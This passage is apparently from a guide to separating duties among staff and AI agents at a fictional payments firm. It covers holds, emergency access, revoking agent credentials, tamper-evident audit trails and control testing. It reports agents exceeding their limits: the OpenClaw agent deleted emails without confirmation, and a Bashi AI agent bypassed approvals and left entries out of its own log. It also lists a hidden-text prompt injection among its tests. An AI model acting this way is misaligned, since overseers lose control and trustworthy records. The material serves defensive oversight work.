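Direct access goes further than the payments firm's rule, which requires Lee to phone an operator. But a button that only pauses one job is much narrower than access to production. A firm that can't guarantee an operator will answer at night could reasonably give its compliance officer such a button.

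### Placing and reviewing a hold

Lee places a hold by filling in a short form. For the retention change, he names the rule that requires six years for dispute evidence and the number the disputes job reads. He also writes that a list of every job that uses the number and a test run on a copy of the data would settle the matter. Ruth's form leaves out her legal reasons.

The person who placed the hold should be able to check the evidence. J.P. Morgan Securities deleted about 47 million electronic communications from early 2018, many of which it was legally required to keep. According to JD Supra, the firm had relied on its archiving supplier's written assurances that the emails were coded for preservation. NBC Chicago, citing the SEC's order, reports that the supplier had not applied the retention settings in one email domain. JPMorgan discovered the loss in October 2019, when a team gathering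 records for legal cases found emails missing. NYU Law records a $4 million penalty. A test run might have exposed the missing settings before the deletion.

Once Lee submits the form, the release service blocks the change. Unlike an approval, which covers one exact revision, a hold has to cover the whole pull request. Otherwise Dana's coding agent could remove the hold by correcting a spelling mistake and submitting a new revision. The hold should also cover any other pull request that changes the same setting.

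Lee reviews his hold on the next working day and then every week. Ruth's holds can last as long as a court case, so she reviews them monthly. If a review date passes without a review, the hold stays in place and the decision goes to a deputy, then to the director.

An agent's hold normally expires after a day if nobody confirms it. Letting a hold expire would be too risky for changes that delete data, move money or alter access, so those holds go to the deputy and stay in force until a person decides.

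### Lifting a hold or overriding it

Lee or his deputy can lift a compliance hold, and Ruth or her deputy can lift a legal one, once the evidence resolves the objection. Whoever lifts the hold records what satisfied them. Most holds should end this way, because the people deciding know the rule and have seen the evidence. But Lee gains nothing from a quick release, so he may keep asking for more evidence after a reasonable person would have stopped.

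If the engineers think a hold is unjustified, they can ask the director outside engineering to override it. The director hears from Lee and Priya, records the reasons and accepts the risk in their own name. The override applies to one hold on one revision. Unlike Lee, the director is accountable for delays as well as breaches. The director also knows less about the rule and may be under pressure from customers, so frequent overrides are a warning sign.

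A director can accept a commercial risk for the firm but can't waive a duty the firm owes to a court. If Ruth has placed a hold to preserve evidence, overriding it wouldn't make deleting that evidence lawful. A director who doubts that the duty exists should get a second legal opinion before deciding.

Dana can supply evidence but can't lift a hold on her own change, because a hold she could lift herself would only be advisory.

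No agent can lift a hold, including the agent that placed it. Dana's coding agent might claim to have fixed every affected job, and Lee's compliance agent might accept that claim as the evidence Lee asked for. A hold placed by mistake wastes a few minutes of Lee's time, but lifting one by mistake may remove the only objection to a harmful change. Agents also can't override a hold, because they can't accept the risk.

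### Unanswered requests

Suppose Priya's deployment agent asks her to approve a release and she doesn't reply. She may disagree, be on a train or never have received the message. If the system treated an hour's silence as consent, anyone could get a release approved by asking while she was asleep. An agent that works through the night might get releases approved this way without anyone intending it.

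If nobody answers a request for approval, it should therefore expire as a refusal, as it does in the system Jing tested. OpenAI advises that an agent should pause and request approval when a legitimate task grows beyond its original scope, but the pause protects the firm only if the agent stays paused when nobody answers.

If requests are refused by default, engineers who can't get an answer will look for a way round the approval gate. The firm can send an unanswered request to a named deputy after 30 minutes and keep a separate route for emergencies. An approval that arrives the next morning shouldn't apply to the old request, since the live system may have changed overnight.

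### The Knight Capital failure

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after an incomplete deployment, according to the SEC's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was adding new code to the system that sent its orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

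Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July 2012, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the deployment, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

On 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, all containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, seven servers handled orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when they were complete.

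Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders at Knight led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

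The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have found the missed server and averted the failure. That seems right, provided the checker looked at the servers. Reviewing the new code again might not have helped, since it worked on the servers where Knight had installed it.

The SEC also found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. Removing the new code could help only if the engineers had diagnosed the fault correctly, and they hadn't. A rollback changes the code in production, so a firm should treat it as a deployment.

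### Emergency access

The payments firm lets one person stop a harmful job but wants two people to repair it. A repair may need powers that the role table normally denies. Emergency access, often called break-glass access, grants those powers for a short time.

A request for emergency access names one person and one incident. For example, Priya might ask for access to the retention job because it is deleting protected records. Omar confirms the request from his own phone, and the access ends automatically after an hour. The system warns her ten minutes beforehand so that it doesn't cut her off halfway through a repair, but she needs to make a new request to extend her access. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to expanding authority indefinitely.

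If Omar doesn't answer, that doesn't count as approval. Priya may still contain the damage under a narrower rule that the firm agreed in advance. She can disconnect the job and block its access to the data, but she can't install new code.

On the next working day, a reviewer who neither wrote the change nor took part in the response compares Priya's actions with the stated incident and checks that no extra access remains. At the payments firm, the internal auditor does this review.

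Agents don't receive emergency access. OpenAI would limit automated responses to containment that people have approved in advance, and leave material or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. For example, the payments firm could let software pause the deletion job when it exceeds a fixed limit, but not let an agent decide how to repair the job.

A three-person on-call team can't promise a second engineer at 3 a.m., when one may be asleep and another on holiday, but it can do much of the checking during the day. Two of the three can write and approve a few emergency scripts, such as one to pause a job and another to cut off an agent. Whoever is on duty can then run a script alone but can't alter it.

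For anything else, the engineer can phone a director. The director may not understand the code but can ask what is wrong and whether the repair can wait until morning. The team member who took no part reviews the incident later. If all three took part, the firm needs a reviewer from outside the team, such as an adviser paid by the hour.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting her emails without doing so. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, according to her post in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue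 OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

A stop command typed into a chat is only another instruction to the agent. The operator needs a control that ends the agent's program directly and works from wherever the operator is.

Ending the program may still not be enough. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. A service may hold a token that still works after the agent has stopped, while work already under way can continue after the firm revokes a credential. For an agent that is doing harm, the operator should usually act in this order:

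1. Stop the running task.
2. Stop the identity service from issuing new credentials to the agent.
3. Revoke the tokens and sessions it already has, and notify the services that accept them.
4. Find and stop any jobs or other agents it started.
5. Check what changed and whether any data left the firm.

The operator should stop the task first, because this limits the damage immediately, unless the system restarts stopped agents automatically. In that case, the operator should block new credentials before stopping the agent. OpenAI's advice also varies the order, starting with stopping the work in response to unsafe activity, but with blocking new credentials when an agent is suspended or compromised.

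Where possible, the operator should revoke only the authority involved in the incident, so that other work can continue. If nobody yet knows which credential is involved, it is safer to revoke them all and restore the harmless ones later.

### Deletion at 02:00

Ruth lifted her hold on the retention change after Dana's coding agent added a list of accounts that the nightly job must skip. The list included the merchant in the court case, but the merchant had a second account under an old trading name that nobody recognised in the test run. Omar approved the change and Priya released it in the evening.

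The job starts at midnight. On a normal night, it deletes about one day's worth of records, those that have just turned seven years old. On the first night under the new rule, it has to delete two years' worth, roughly 730 times as much. At 02:00 it is still running and reaches the merchant's second account, whose records the firm has a legal duty to preserve.

Lee's compliance agent detects the deletions in the audit trail because the account has the same company registration number as the merchant in Ruth's original hold. It alerts Lee and places a new hold, which only prevents the change from being deployed again.

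Lee phones Priya, who is on call, and then Ruth. If Priya doesn't answer within five minutes, he phones Omar, the next person on the rota. Priya pauses the job from her phone at 02:09 without waiting for anyone's agreement.

Stopping Priya's deployment agent would not help, because it finished its work the previous evening and its token has expired. The job runs under its own account, so she gets emergency access, with Omar's confirmation, and removes the job's permission to delete records in case the scheduler restarts it. She also keeps the latest backups from expiring.

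| Person or agent | May do | Must leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Explain the code and propose a correction | Approving or releasing the correction, lifting holds |
| Omar | Confirm Priya's emergency access, approve the correction | Releasing the correction |
| Priya | Pause the job, block its access, protect the backups, release the approved correction | Approving the correction, deciding which records the firm must preserve |
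| Lee | Call Priya and Ruth, confirm his agent's hold | Changing the job or its data |
| Ruth | Decide which records the duty covers and whom to inform, place a legal hold | Restoring the records |
| Dana's coding agent | Draft the correction when Dana asks | Approving or releasing it |
| Dana's review agent | Comment on the draft | Approving it |
| Priya's deployment agent | Release the correction after Omar approves it and Priya decides to release it | Emergency access, restoring data |
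| Lee's compliance agent | Alert Lee, place a hold, keep checking the audit trail | Pausing the job, lifting holds |
| Ruth's legal agent | Search her files for the merchant's other accounts, place a hold | Contacting the court or the merchant, lifting holds |

With the job paused, the correction can wait until morning. The firm will keep some records slightly longer than intended, which is a much smaller problem than losing evidence. If Priya rushed out the previous version instead, she might repeat Knight's mistake of changing working code before anyone understood the fault.

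In the morning, Ruth confirms that the merchant has no other accounts and lists the records the firm has to recover. Dana's agent adds the missing account to the list, and a new test run shows registration numbers as well as names. Ruth and Lee check the results and lift their holds. Omar approves the correction and Priya releases it. Priya also restores the deleted records from the backups, under a separate change that Omar has approved. Some of the records may be newer than the last backup or missing from it, so Ruth decides what to tell the court.

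The firm also adds a limit that pauses the job if it is about to delete more than three times its usual number of records. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted trades piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. A working limit on the retention job would have paused it soon after midnight, well before it reached the merchant's second account.

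## Keeping records that show who did what

The morning after the nightly job deleted the merchant's records, the payments firm's internal auditor has to establish whether someone approved the change before it went live, and whether that person was allowed to approve it and independent of its author. The auditor should be able to establish this from the audit trail, without relying on anyone's memory. Bashi AI couldn't do so for the 71 changes approved only through agent sessions in Manji's account.

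### What a record has to contain

OpenAI lists the minimum an agent's records should contain: who started the work, the agent and its task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, the result and its material effect, and a link to the firm's other security logs. NIST's control AU-3, written for systems in general, requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. A release record could satisfy AU-3 without naming an approver, and neither list explicitly covers what the approver saw. The payments firm therefore combines the two lists and adds to them.

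| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Initiating person | Nobody can tell whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Agent, version and controlling person | An auditor can't repeat the owner check or find the instructions the agent had that day |
| Task | An agent that exceeded its task looks like one that completed it |
| Exact change | An approval of one revision can pass for an approval of another |
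| Rule and its version | Nobody can tell whether someone had loosened the gate |
| Decision | A blocked attempt looks like a completed action |
| Approver, and their role that day | An approval from someone without the authority looks valid |
| What the approver saw | A careless approval looks like one based on incomplete information |
| Time | An approval added after the release looks like one given before it |
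| Result | The trail shows permission but not what changed |
| Holds and overrides | A change that someone forced past an objection looks uncontested |

Auditors have to check the approver's role against a history of permissions, because the current list may have changed since the approval. AWS recommends immediate alerts whenever someone modifies an agent's permissions, and dated records of every access review. The firm needs the same history for people. If Omar changes teams in December, an auditor in March should still be able to confirm that he had permission to approve the retention change in November.

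NIST's AU-8 requires timestamps to be in Coordinated Universal Time or have a known offset from it, and lets the organisation choose their precision. At Bashi AI, where an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, timestamps rounded to the minute would not have shown the order of the merges.

NIST's AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, which sets requirements for cloud services that US federal agencies use, includes approvals among those actions. Digital signatures are one way to provide the evidence, but a signature proves only that someone or something used a particular key. If Bashi AI had signed its approvals with a key that Manji's agent sessions could use, it would have had 71 valid signatures and still not known which decisions were his. Using Omar's key should therefore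 require a step that no agent can perform, such as a confirmation on his phone.

### Reconstructing the release

The release service writes its decision to the trail before it installs anything, then adds the result as a linked entry, so a decision with no result points to a release that failed halfway. The two entries for the retention change are combined below, with hashes shortened and all times on 10 November 2026.

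| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | 418 |
| Initiating person | Dana |
| Agent | Coding agent, version 3.2, instruction file 27; controlling person Dana |
| Task | Keep customer records for five years and dispute evidence for six; skip accounts under a legal hold |
| Exact change | Revision `7c1e`, program `9f4b` |
| Rule | Retention rule, version 12: passing tests, approval by an independent owner of the file, no open holds, release by the release manager |
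| Approver | Omar, an owner of the file under role table version 8; approved `7c1e` at 16:40 |
| What the approver saw | Changed lines, test results, and a list of affected accounts by name only (`d20a`) |
| Holds | Lee lifted his at 15:10 after a test run; Ruth lifted hers at 15:55, reasons in legal file 63 |
| Override | None |
| Decision | Allowed at 18:20; Priya chose to release, through her deployment agent |
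| Result | Program `9f4b` installed at 18:24; first run at midnight |

The auditor starts with the program in production, whose hash is `9f4b`. The build record connects that program to revision `7c1e`, which Omar approved 100 minutes before the release. Role table version 8 shows that he was allowed to approve it. Dana controls the agent that wrote the change, so Omar was independent of the author. Priya, who released the change, was independent of both. Lee and Ruth had lifted their holds before Omar gave his approval.

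So the release followed the firm's rules, even though it destroyed evidence. The record also shows that Omar saw account names but no company registration numbers, so he had little chance of recognising the merchant's second account under its old trading name. If the record had left out what he saw, the auditor might have blamed him for carelessness and left the test run unchanged.

Later entries, which cover the deletions and Priya's pause at 02:09, also carry the number 418. Without it, the code platform, the build service, the release service and the database would each hold part of the record, with nothing to link the parts. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers and central logging for this reason. They suggest asking whether the company could reconstruct every step of an agent's transaction that an auditor picked at random.

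### Protecting the trail

The gate has to write the record, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out, as one at Bashi AI did. The gate handles every request, so it can also record the refused ones. OpenAI wants investigators to be able to distinguish between unsafe attempts that a control blocked and unauthorised effects that went ahead.

NIST's AU-9 requires organisations to protect both the records and the logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. It offers several optional additions, which the payments firm adapts as follows:

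- The trail is in a separate cloud account, managed by a finance systems team that has no part in releases or in running agents.
- The gates can add entries but can't change or delete them.
- Everyone else with access can only read.
- Deleting entries at the end of their retention period takes two people from different teams.

NIST's strictest option is hardware that can be written only once. A recordable disc qualifies, but a USB drive with a write-protect switch doesn't, because someone can flip the switch back.

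Keeping the audit log in a separate folder on the agent's own machine isn't enough to protect it. During one of Jing's tests without a sandbox, two attack commands reached the live system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. Jing's checks caught the deletion, and Jing restored the file. An audit log reachable through that share would have been just as exposed.

The firm also has to decide what happens when logging fails. NIST lets organisations choose among responses that include overwriting the oldest records and shutting the system down. The payments firm's release service blocks any release it can't record. Pausing a job must still work, because a full log shouldn't prevent anyone from stopping a job that is destroying evidence. Priya can record the pause afterwards and mark the entry as late.

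### A chain of three entries

An append-only setting depends on whoever administers the storage. A hash chain makes tampering visible even if that setting fails, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function, the chain value is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose each entry reduces to a two-digit number, eₙ, and H returns the last two digits of 3 × hₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The chain starts from zero. After the incident, someone alters Omar's entry to claim that he saw the registration numbers, which changes the entry's number from 27 to 29.

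| Entry | Content | Original chain value | Recalculated after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth lifts her hold | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 2. Omar approves | 27, altered to 29 | 3 × 41 + 27 = 150, so 50 | 3 × 41 + 29 = 152, so 52 |
| 3. Priya releases | 58 | 3 × 50 + 58 = 208, so 08 | 3 × 52 + 58 = 214, so 14 |

The trail still contains 50 for the second entry, but the altered content gives 52, so the auditor knows something changed. Removing or reordering entries would usually cause a mismatch too. With this toy function, a forger could find other content that also gives 50, such as 127. No practical way to do this is known for SHA-256, a standard hash function.

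A forger who can rewrite the whole trail could replace 50 with 52 and 08 with 14 to make the chain consistent again. They could also delete the last entry, because the first two form a valid chain by themselves. To catch both, the internal auditor receives the latest chain value every evening and keeps it outside the trail. Either forgery would show because the trail would no longer end in 08, the value in the auditor's copy.

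A hash chain can't detect an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false when the gate wrote it. If Priya released a program by hand without using the release service, the chain would still be valid. The firm therefore checks the trail against an independent list of the programs running in production, looking for a release record for each.

### Signed build records

To reconstruct what happened, the auditor has to link revision `7c1e`, which Omar read, to program `9f4b`, which ran. A signed build record provides that link. The open project in-toto provides a format for signed statements about the steps that produce software. Another open project, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines what a build record should contain and how far to trust it.

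For the retention change, the build service writes a statement that lists the program's hash, the source revision, the build instructions, the libraries used and the build service's own identity. It signs the statement with a private key. Before installing the program, the release service checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash and the revision.

SLSA's build levels describe how hard the statement is to forge. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. Without these protections, a build script that Dana's agent had altered could sign a statement falsely linking a harmful program to a harmless revision.

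A genuine build record shows where a program came from, but not that anyone approved the source or that the code is correct, so the firm still needs the approval entry. An optional addition to NIST's AU-10 links the two by requiring a check at release that the reviewer's identity is still tied to the exact information being released.

### Records lost under load

A well-protected audit trail can still be incomplete. Jing's system recorded every step when it handled one action at a time, but it lost records when several processes wrote to the log at once.

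| Processes writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

Some entries were also cut off partway, leaving 12 broken lines. The system skipped broken lines without warning, so anyone reading the log would have had no sign that it was incomplete. Jing's fix makes each process lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the entry is on the disk. With the fix, each write took about 4.5 times as long.

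That delay hardly matters for a release that takes several minutes, but the losses could ruin an audit trail. Suppose that each release at the payments firm produces ten entries and that the firm loses 9.66% of them at random. Only about 36% of releases would have a complete trail (0.9034¹⁰). If the firm lost 31.32% of entries, only about 2% would. Real losses would probably cluster in busy periods, so more releases would have complete trails, but those periods are also when an agent is most likely to be acting too fast for people to follow.

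Jing tested a plain log file on one Windows computer, so the percentages don't apply to other systems. A database designed for simultaneous writes should avoid the problem. The firm can also number the entries for each change, so that a missing number reveals a lost entry.

A long log can also slow the gates, which search it to check whether an approval is still unused. With 50,000 entries, Jing's system originally took about 164 milliseconds to find a recent entry. Reading the file from the end cut this to 0.83 milliseconds, although finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 entries within a month or two.

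### The agent's own explanation

OpenAI distinguishes between logs from the access gateway, which show what an agent attempted and with what authority, and logs from the software that runs the agent. The second kind may include the agent's plan and stated reasons, which can help explain why it acted. At the payments firm, these logs might show that the coding agent searched for the merchant's accounts by name and never tried the registration number, which would help Dana correct the agent's instructions.

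The coding agent's explanations do not prove that anyone authorised a change. If the agent writes "Ruth has cleared this change", it may have misread a comment or followed a planted sentence, and even an honest explanation may not describe what led the model to act. The proof that Ruth lifted her hold is the entry the release service wrote when she did so from her own login. The firm stores the agent's explanations separately and labels them as the agent's account.

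An agent's memory of its own past actions needs the same caution. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, describes PoEM, a system that keeps a chained log of the safety steps that actually ran. The agent may skip a step only if this log shows that it already ran, so a forged memory of a completed test doesn't let the agent skip that test.

### How long to keep the records

Few rules on record-keeping mention software approvals, but several could cover the logs that contain them.

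| Rule | Whose records | Minimum period | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk AI systems, kept by their providers and by the organisations that use them | Six months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10.5.1 | Audit logs of systems within the standard's scope | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | In force |
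| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Rule 17a-4 | Business records that broker-dealers must keep | Commonly three or six years, depending on the record | In force; current electronic storage rules since May 2023 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Most deployment agents probably aren't high-risk, so these articles may not apply to the payments firm's agents. For remote biometric identification, though, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified each result, which is similar to the approver field.

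PCI DSS probably applies to the firm's release service, because the service can change systems that handle card data. Rule 17a-4 doesn't apply, because the firm isn't a broker-dealer. A broker-dealer should ask its lawyers whether the rule covers a particular approval record, because the rule lists types of business record and doesn't name deployment logs. The rule lets broker-dealers keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or in a system with a complete audit trail of changes and deletions.

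NIST's AU-11 lets each organisation decide how long to keep audit records. The payments firm keeps its decision entries for seven years, because it must keep dispute evidence for six and someone could discover a wrongful deletion near the end of that time. It must keep the old role tables, rules and public keys for just as long. An auditor in 2032 couldn't interpret "role table version 8" without a copy of it, or check a signature without the right key.

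### Privacy and legal advice

A trail that recorded everything would also keep personal data that should be deleted. The retention change is meant to delete old customer records, so copying them into a seven-year log would defeat its purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* points out that AI logs often contain personal data, including operators' names and users' inputs. It argues that the Act's six-month minimum helps justify keeping the logs that long. The payments firm can't rely on that minimum for agents outside the high-risk class, so it needs its own written reason for each retention period.

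OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content while preserving the references and decision data that a reviewer needs. The firm therefore keeps the list of accounts that Omar saw in a restricted store and puts only its hash, `d20a`, in the trail. When the list's retention period ends, the firm can discard it without breaking the hash chain. The auditor can't see what Omar saw once the list is gone, so the firm keeps such lists for as long as a dispute over the deletion is likely.

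Hashing doesn't make short values anonymous. Anyone with the hash of an eight-digit account number could hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. A long list is much harder to guess from its hash, and adding a random secret to the list before hashing protects it further.

Recording whole sessions, including everything Dana types to her agent, is more intrusive. NIST treats this as a separate control, AU-14, and advises organisations to use it only in well-defined situations and after consulting lawyers. The payments firm keeps agents' prompts and explanations for six months, then deletes them unless an investigation is open.

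Legal advice needs stricter separation. Ruth's hold entry refers to legal file 63 instead of giving her reasons. That precaution fails if a central logging tool captures her legal agent's prompts, which may include her assessment of the court case. Engineers could then read that assessment, and the opposing party might argue that the firm had given up privilege by sharing it so widely. The firm therefore keeps the legal agent's prompts and documents in a store that only the legal function can open.

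| Part of the trail | Who may read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, approvals, holds and results | Lee, his compliance agent, the internal auditor and security engineers; others only for the changes or matters the role table gives them | Seven years |
| Material the approver saw | The approver, Lee and the internal auditor | Until a dispute is unlikely |
| Other agents' prompts and explanations | The agent's controlling person; security engineers and the internal auditor during an investigation | Six months |
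| Legal reasons and the legal agent's prompts | Ruth and her deputy | As long as the legal file |

Lee's compliance agent can read the decisions but not the prompts, because a prompt may contain the planted sentence that misled another agent. If the internal auditor needs to know whether a legal hold was justified, Ruth can confirm that a reason exists without disclosing it, or the firm can ask an outside lawyer to check.

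The entries about the 02:00 deletion could now be used as evidence in the merchant's court case. Ruth places a legal hold on them, the list Omar saw, and the coding agent's prompts so that none of them expires before the case ends.

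## Testing the separation and counting its cost

The internal auditor could reconstruct how the retention change was released, but one well-documented release is little evidence about the firm's other changes. A gate may also have a gap that nobody has tried to use. The payments firm therefore tests its separation in four ways, starting with the cheapest, and tracks what the separation costs.

### Four tests, in order

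The first test compares the role table with the permissions that people and agents have. The auditor exports the permissions from the code platform, the identity service, the release service and the cloud accounts, then combines those held by each person and the agents that person controls. Suppose the export shows that Dana's review agent can submit approvals, a permission left over from a summer trial. Either the permission or the table is wrong, and someone has to decide which. AWS notes that software can scan every agent's role daily, and recommends reviewing the findings weekly.

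For the second test, a tester attempts forbidden actions in a copy of the system that has the same gates but invented customer records. Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026), in *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, argue that testers should trigger a rule and watch it work, not just read the setting that should enforce it, and that they should use the same routes as agents. A platform may block an approval on its website but accept it through its programming interface (API), which most agents use. All three work for PwC, which sells advice on controls, but this claim is easy to check.

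| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Dana approves her coding agent's change on the website | The approval doesn't count |
| Dana's review agent approves the same change through the API | The approval doesn't count |
| The coding agent alters the change after Omar approves it | Omar has to approve it again |
| Lee's compliance agent asks the release service to deploy | The service refuses |
| An agent's login sets the required approvals to zero | The platform refuses |
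| A letter with hidden text tells Ruth's agent to lift a hold | The hold stays |
| Someone removes the file of rules that a gate reads | The gate refuses every change |
| Omar approves a sound change by Dana and Priya releases it | The change goes live |

The last attempt should succeed, because a gate that refused everything would pass all the other tests. The tester also checks that the audit trail recorded each refusal. The copy's settings may differ from the live system's, so the firm repeats a few harmless attempts on the live system, such as merging an unapproved spelling correction to a help page. OpenAI advises reassessing an agent whenever it gains new tools, data or autonomy, so the firm repeats the second test then too.

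In the third test, the auditor traces real changes from the request to the effect. Half of the traces start from requests and half from programs running in production, because a program that someone installed by hand may have no request. The trace should continue past a successful installation to what the change did. Acciarri and Sullivan report that at the company whose agents paid commissions larger than its margins, an internal audit found the problem only by manually analyzing margins across systems. For the retention change, the auditor would have to check which records the nightly job deleted.

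The fourth test searches every change for an approval from the author's own side. A script repeats the owner check on each change, using that day's record of who controlled which account, and lists the failures. It also lists changes that had no approval and changes merged while a gate's settings differed from usual. Manji needed a similar search to find the 71 changes at Bashi AI.

The people who own the pipeline shouldn't run these tests. They could correct a setting before a test and change it back afterwards. More probably, they would test only the routes they thought of when they built the gates, and so miss the same gaps again. At the payments firm, the internal auditor chooses the changes to trace, keeps the list of forbidden attempts and reads the raw results. The engineers can still write the scripts, explain the system and run the second test automatically after every change to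 a gate. The auditor may not propose or deploy anything in the live system, so an outside tester makes the attempts there, using accounts that the firm closes afterwards.

### What a sample can prove

Tracing a change takes time, so the auditor can trace only a sample. Suppose a share p of all changes break the rules. The chance that a random sample of n changes contains no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

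The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 changes, 0.05^(1/25) is about 0.887, so p is about 11%. The table applies the formula to a firm that makes 200 changes each working day, or 4,000 in a month of 20 working days.

| Changes traced, none with a violation | Highest rate still plausible | Violations a month at that rate |
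|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 452 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 195 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 40 |

A clean sample of 25 is therefore compatible with hundreds of violations a month, or with none. The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the changes at random. The sample proves almost nothing if Dana's team chooses which 25 to show.

Sampling is least reliable for finding rare events. At Bashi AI, a script turned off the approval requirement for ten seconds and merged one pull request. A sample of 25 from 4,000 changes has a 0.6% chance of including any particular merge. A search of every record would find the Bashi AI merge, provided the records include changes to settings. Sensitive changes are often few enough for the auditor to trace all of them, for example if only 30 changes a month delete data.

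Many firms can't search every change, because their records are incomplete. Perforce (2026), a software vendor, surveyed 820 technology professionals and reports that only 39% of organisations have fully automated audit trails. The rest have to trace samples by hand until their logging improves.

A complete search can still miss violations. It can't find a change that nobody logged. If the register names the wrong controlling person, the script will omit an approval it should have listed. The search also can't show whether Omar used his login himself or lent it to Dana, or whether he read the change before approving it. The script may also contain a mistake, so the auditor first runs it on records from the copy of the system, where the tester has planted a few violations. The firm then uses the search for questions software can answer and traces a sample for those that need judgement, such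 as whether Omar saw enough information to decide.

### Signs of failure

Between tests, a few figures can suggest that the separation has stopped working. Each of them also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Nobody reads the changes | The approver read an earlier draft, or the change is one word |
| Approval rates near 100% | Approval is a formality | Authors fix or withdraw bad changes during review |
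| A growing number of overrides | People use overrides to avoid the gates | A new rule raises false alarms, or the firm makes more changes overall |
| Unused permissions | An agent kept access from an old task | The agent needs it for a yearly job or for work next month |
| An agent whose controlling person has left or died | Nobody answers for the agent or can stop it | Someone has taken over, but the register is out of date |
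| Holds that nobody lifts | Nobody reviews them, or the staff who placed them keep asking for more evidence | A court case is still running |
| No holds at all | Compliance and legal staff aren't looking, or don't dare to object | They raise problems early, so authors fix them before release |

If an agent's registered owner has left the firm, the owner check will never find a match with the approver. Every change from that agent would pass the check, even if Dana now gives it instructions and approves its work. The gate should reject all changes from such an agent.

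*Implementing Technology Change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards, the committees that review changes before release, approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance, but suggested that many may serve more to coordinate changes so they don't conflict, which would rarely require rejecting one.

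The figures alone don't show which explanation is right. For quick approvals, the auditor can compare the time taken with the length of the change and ask the approver to explain a few of the decisions. If Lee's agent never places a hold, the tester can submit, in the copy of the system, a change that clearly breaks a retention rule and see whether the agent places a hold.

### What the separation costs

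If each of the 200 daily changes takes six minutes to review, review takes 20 hours a day, nearly three people's full-time work. If only one change in ten needs a human, it takes two hours. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since the changes left for people are the risky ones. At 15 minutes each, those 20 changes would take five hours. Six minutes is already short for a large change, and would allow about 0.4 seconds per line for the 922-line pull request at Bashi AI.

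Changes often spend longer waiting for review than being reviewed. One that takes six minutes to review may wait a day for someone to open it. Opsera (2026), which sells software delivery tools, reports that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times longer for review than those written by people. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, also from a vendor, links AI use to a rise in median time in review of 91% in its 2025 data and 441% in its 2026 data. Faros AI also found that pull requests had become larger, which probably explains part of the delay.

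Gates also block changes they should allow. Jing's fullest arrangement wrongly blocked 11% of legitimate tasks. At that rate, the payments firm's gates would block 22 legitimate changes a day, and sorting them out would take 11 hours at half an hour each. Even a 2% rate would take two hours a day, as much time as having people review one change in ten.

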